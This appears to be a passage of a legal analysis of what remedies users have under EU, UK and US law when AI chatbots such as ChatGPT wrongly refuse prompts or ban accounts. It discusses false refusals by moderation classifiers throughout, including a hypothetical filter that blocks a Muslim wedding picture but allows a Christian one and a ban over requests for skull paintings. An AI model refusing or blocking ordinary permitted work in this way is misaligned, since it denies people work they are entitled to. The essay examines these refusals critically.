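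Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, follows Politico's reporting that it excludes most conversations. A request for the names of candidates in a local election would fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for might not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They add that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. The Commission has left the question open and will probably settle it through its supervision of OpenAI.

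For an individual complaint, the choice of label matters more than the boundary between search and chat. A search engine is not an online platform, so designating a service as one doesn't give users the complaint system of Article 20 or the settlement bodies of Article 21. The duty to give reasons applies only if search engines are hosting services. The Act doesn't specify whether they are, but Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they are, because its list of intermediary services looks complete and hosting is the closest match, given that search engines store users' queries.

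Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given refused users more rights, but Stan warns that it would also have implied that the chatbot's answers are someone else's material, because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload. The concern is reasonable, although the classification alone wouldn't have shielded OpenAI. Article 6 of the Act protects a host only for information that a user provided, and OpenAI would still have had to show that ChatGPT's answers qualify.

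Users have the best claim under Article 14 when a search is refused. That article binds search engines whether or not they host anything, and a query is plainly information from the user. If someone asks ChatGPT to search for the history of a massacre and it refuses because of the word "massacre", the user can argue that OpenAI did not apply its restrictions objectively and proportionately. The user can complain to the national regulator for digital services, which can pass the complaint to the regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company. The regulator deals with the breach of the Act but doesn't run the search for the user.

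The other benefits of the designation help users as a group. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists yearly independent audits, access to internal data for approved researchers, and public reports on moderation twice a year. OpenAI also has to assess risks to fundamental rights, which could include wrongly refusing requests about one religion. If researchers obtained a sample of real refusals, they could estimate what share were mistakes, which nobody outside the company can do now. But they could get this data only for research on such large-scale risks, and OpenAI may argue that ordinary chat is not part of the designated service.

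### What the companies report

In its reports, OpenAI seems to take a broader view of the Act than the narrow reading of the designation. Its report for 2025 covers ChatGPT's chat interface as well as ChatGPT Search, the catalogue of GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of Sora. OpenAI also refers to complaints under Article 20 and to out-of-court settlement. Listing a service is not an admission that every duty applies to it, but having listed ChatGPT, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that ChatGPT bans have nothing to do with the Act.

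Anthropic takes a narrower view of what the Act covers. Its report for May to December 2025 deals with the features of the Claude website that it considers subject to the Act. The report covers measures against accounts, and web addresses that Anthropic tells its search provider to block. Anthropic notes that the training and prompt classifiers behind Claude's refusals also operate in parts of the service outside the Act.

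Both companies report the number of complaints, and how many succeeded, in separate data tables rather than in their written reports. The tables have to follow a standard EU template, which Anthropic says is not always suitable for a service like Claude.

OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, which could help users because suspending the service requires a statement of reasons. A user who received a warning without an explanation could cite this classification when asking which prompt caused it. OpenAI could answer that it chose the nearest available category in a form, which may well be true, but the user would at least have a specific legal argument.

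The Act also requires providers, except most small companies, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. For this requirement, OpenAI's report for 2024 cites a 42% improvement in an internal measure of its moderation classifier, but without the starting point, readers can't tell how often the classifier is wrong. The random sample of blocked prompts proposed earlier would supply that figure.

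### The complaint form for UK users

The UK's Online Safety Act gives British users another route. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) offers them a form to complain that the company used "proactive technology", such as a classifier, to moderate content in a way that doesn't comply with its terms. This is close to the definition of a false refusal. If OpenAI's terms allow a painting of a skull and a classifier blocks it, the painter can fairly say the classifier didn't follow the terms.

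OpenAI aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days, although complicated ones may take longer. Users elsewhere are told only that this will happen "promptly". OpenAI says it will follow up only if it needs or has more information, and that it will consider how the complaint might improve its processes. It doesn't promise to reverse the block, so the form may help later users more than the painter. The separate appeal against enforcement action is better for someone who has lost an account.

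### European data protection and consumer law

The Digital Services Act leaves other EU laws in force, and two of them can apply even if a chatbot isn't a host. One is the General Data Protection Regulation. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a company may make such decisions because a contract requires them, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

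Refusing to generate a picture is usually an automated decision, but it rarely has a significant effect. Losing an account used for work could well be significant, but at OpenAI a person has typically reviewed the violations that led to the ban. Article 22 could therefore exclude most refusals because their effects are too minor, and many bans because a person was involved in the decision.

The same regulation gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, usually free and within a month. This probably includes any flags and violation counts attached to their account, although the company can withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people. For someone whose prompts keep being refused, this right may be more useful than Article 22, because the data could show how close the account is to a ban.

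Under a 1993 consumer law directive, a standard contract term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business end the contract at its own discretion when the consumer can't. Midjourney's right to ban a user "at any time, and for any reason" could well be such a term, though users can normally cancel too. If a written term has more than one possible meaning, the reading that favours the consumer prevails. A user could rely on this when a phrase such as "inappropriate use" leads to a penalty, but it helps less against a single refusal, because the provider can reply that it never promised to answer every prompt.

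Users have won cases of this kind against social networks. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for two people after Facebook deleted their posts and suspended their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could set rules stricter than the law. But it held the relevant terms invalid because Facebook had not committed to telling users when it deleted their posts, or to warning them before it suspended their accounts, giving reasons and letting them respond.

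In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a paying user of X. The network had hidden his account from search results after its software wrongly associated a post with child sexual exploitation. The court found that X had broken Articles 12 and 17 of the Digital Services Act. In a related case, it also treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

These rulings are good precedents for someone banned by a chatbot company, since the contract and the loss are similar. They are much less useful to someone whose prompt was refused, because Facebook and X had restricted posts that users had written and published.

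### The United States

An American user's claim mostly depends on the contract. OpenAI's terms allow it to withhold access when it "reasonably" believes this is necessary, so a banned customer can argue that the belief was unreasonable. Before making a formal claim, the customer has to fill in the form described in OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*. If they can't settle within 60 days, either side may begin arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Users can opt out of mandatory arbitration, but someone who has lost a $20 monthly subscription has little reason to pursue the claim in arbitration or in court.

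The constitutional right to free speech doesn't help a refused user, because it restrains the government, not private companies. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed Donald Trump's suit against Twitter over his ban partly for this reason. Twitter, by then renamed X, later paid to settle the case, and Meta and YouTube settled similar ones. But settlements set no precedent, and few banned users have as much bargaining power as a president.

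Providers can also invoke their own free speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social network engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A company could argue by analogy that it can't be forced to draw a picture it objects to. The analogy is reasonable for a rule that people at the company chose, but weaker for a classifier's mistake, which expresses nobody's view. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when a company leaves such decisions to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

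Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, gives online services a further defence when they restrict access in good faith to material they consider objectionable. Courts have applied it to social networks that removed posts or accounts. It is less certain how it applies when a company blocks a picture that its own model would have made.

### A blocked wedding picture

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT for a picture of a Muslim wedding. The filter blocks it five times but allows a Christian wedding every time she asks for one. She can write to OpenAI's contact point and insist under Article 12 that a person answer. She can also ask for the flags attached to her account and complain to the French regulator that OpenAI applied its rules arbitrarily.

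OpenAI could object that generating an image is not searching the web, so neither Article 12 nor Article 14 covers her request. If the regulator agrees, she has no remedy under the Digital Services Act. Otherwise, she has a serious complaint about unequal treatment, but no clear right to reasons under Article 17 and no access to a settlement body. Her data request is the step most likely to produce an answer, because it doesn't depend on how the law classifies ChatGPT.

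A woman in California with the same results has no comparable right to be told why. State law forbids businesses to discriminate by religion, but she would generally have to prove intent, and a filter that learned a bad association from its training data is poor evidence of intent. OpenAI could also argue that the filter reacted to the prompt and not to her, since it would also have refused a Christian photographer who typed the same words. Realistically, she can send feedback, publicize what happened or use another image generator.

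### A banned paying account

Suppose a painter in Berlin pays for ChatGPT every month and loses his account after requesting ten versions of a skull against a radiant sun. His case is much stronger, because Article 17 lists account closure and OpenAI's stated reason is what he typed. If ChatGPT hosts his conversations, OpenAI has to tell him which term he broke, which prompts it relied on and whether software made the decision. He should appeal through OpenAI first and cite Article 20, though OpenAI may deny that the article covers ordinary chat.

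If the appeal fails, he can sue in Germany as a consumer and rely on the ruling against Facebook. He could ask the court to restore the account or order a refund for the time he paid for but could not use. If he uses the account mainly to make pictures to sell, he probably isn't a consumer and would lose these protections. He would keep any rights under the Digital Services Act, which also covers business users.

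A painter in Ohio would start with the same voluntary appeal. After that he could submit the dispute form, wait up to 60 days and go to arbitration, or to court if he had opted out of arbitration in time. He would have to argue that nobody could reasonably see a danger in ten paintings of a skull, and he might well be right. But he would probably recover no more than the unused part of his subscription, and an arbitrator might not order OpenAI to restore his account.
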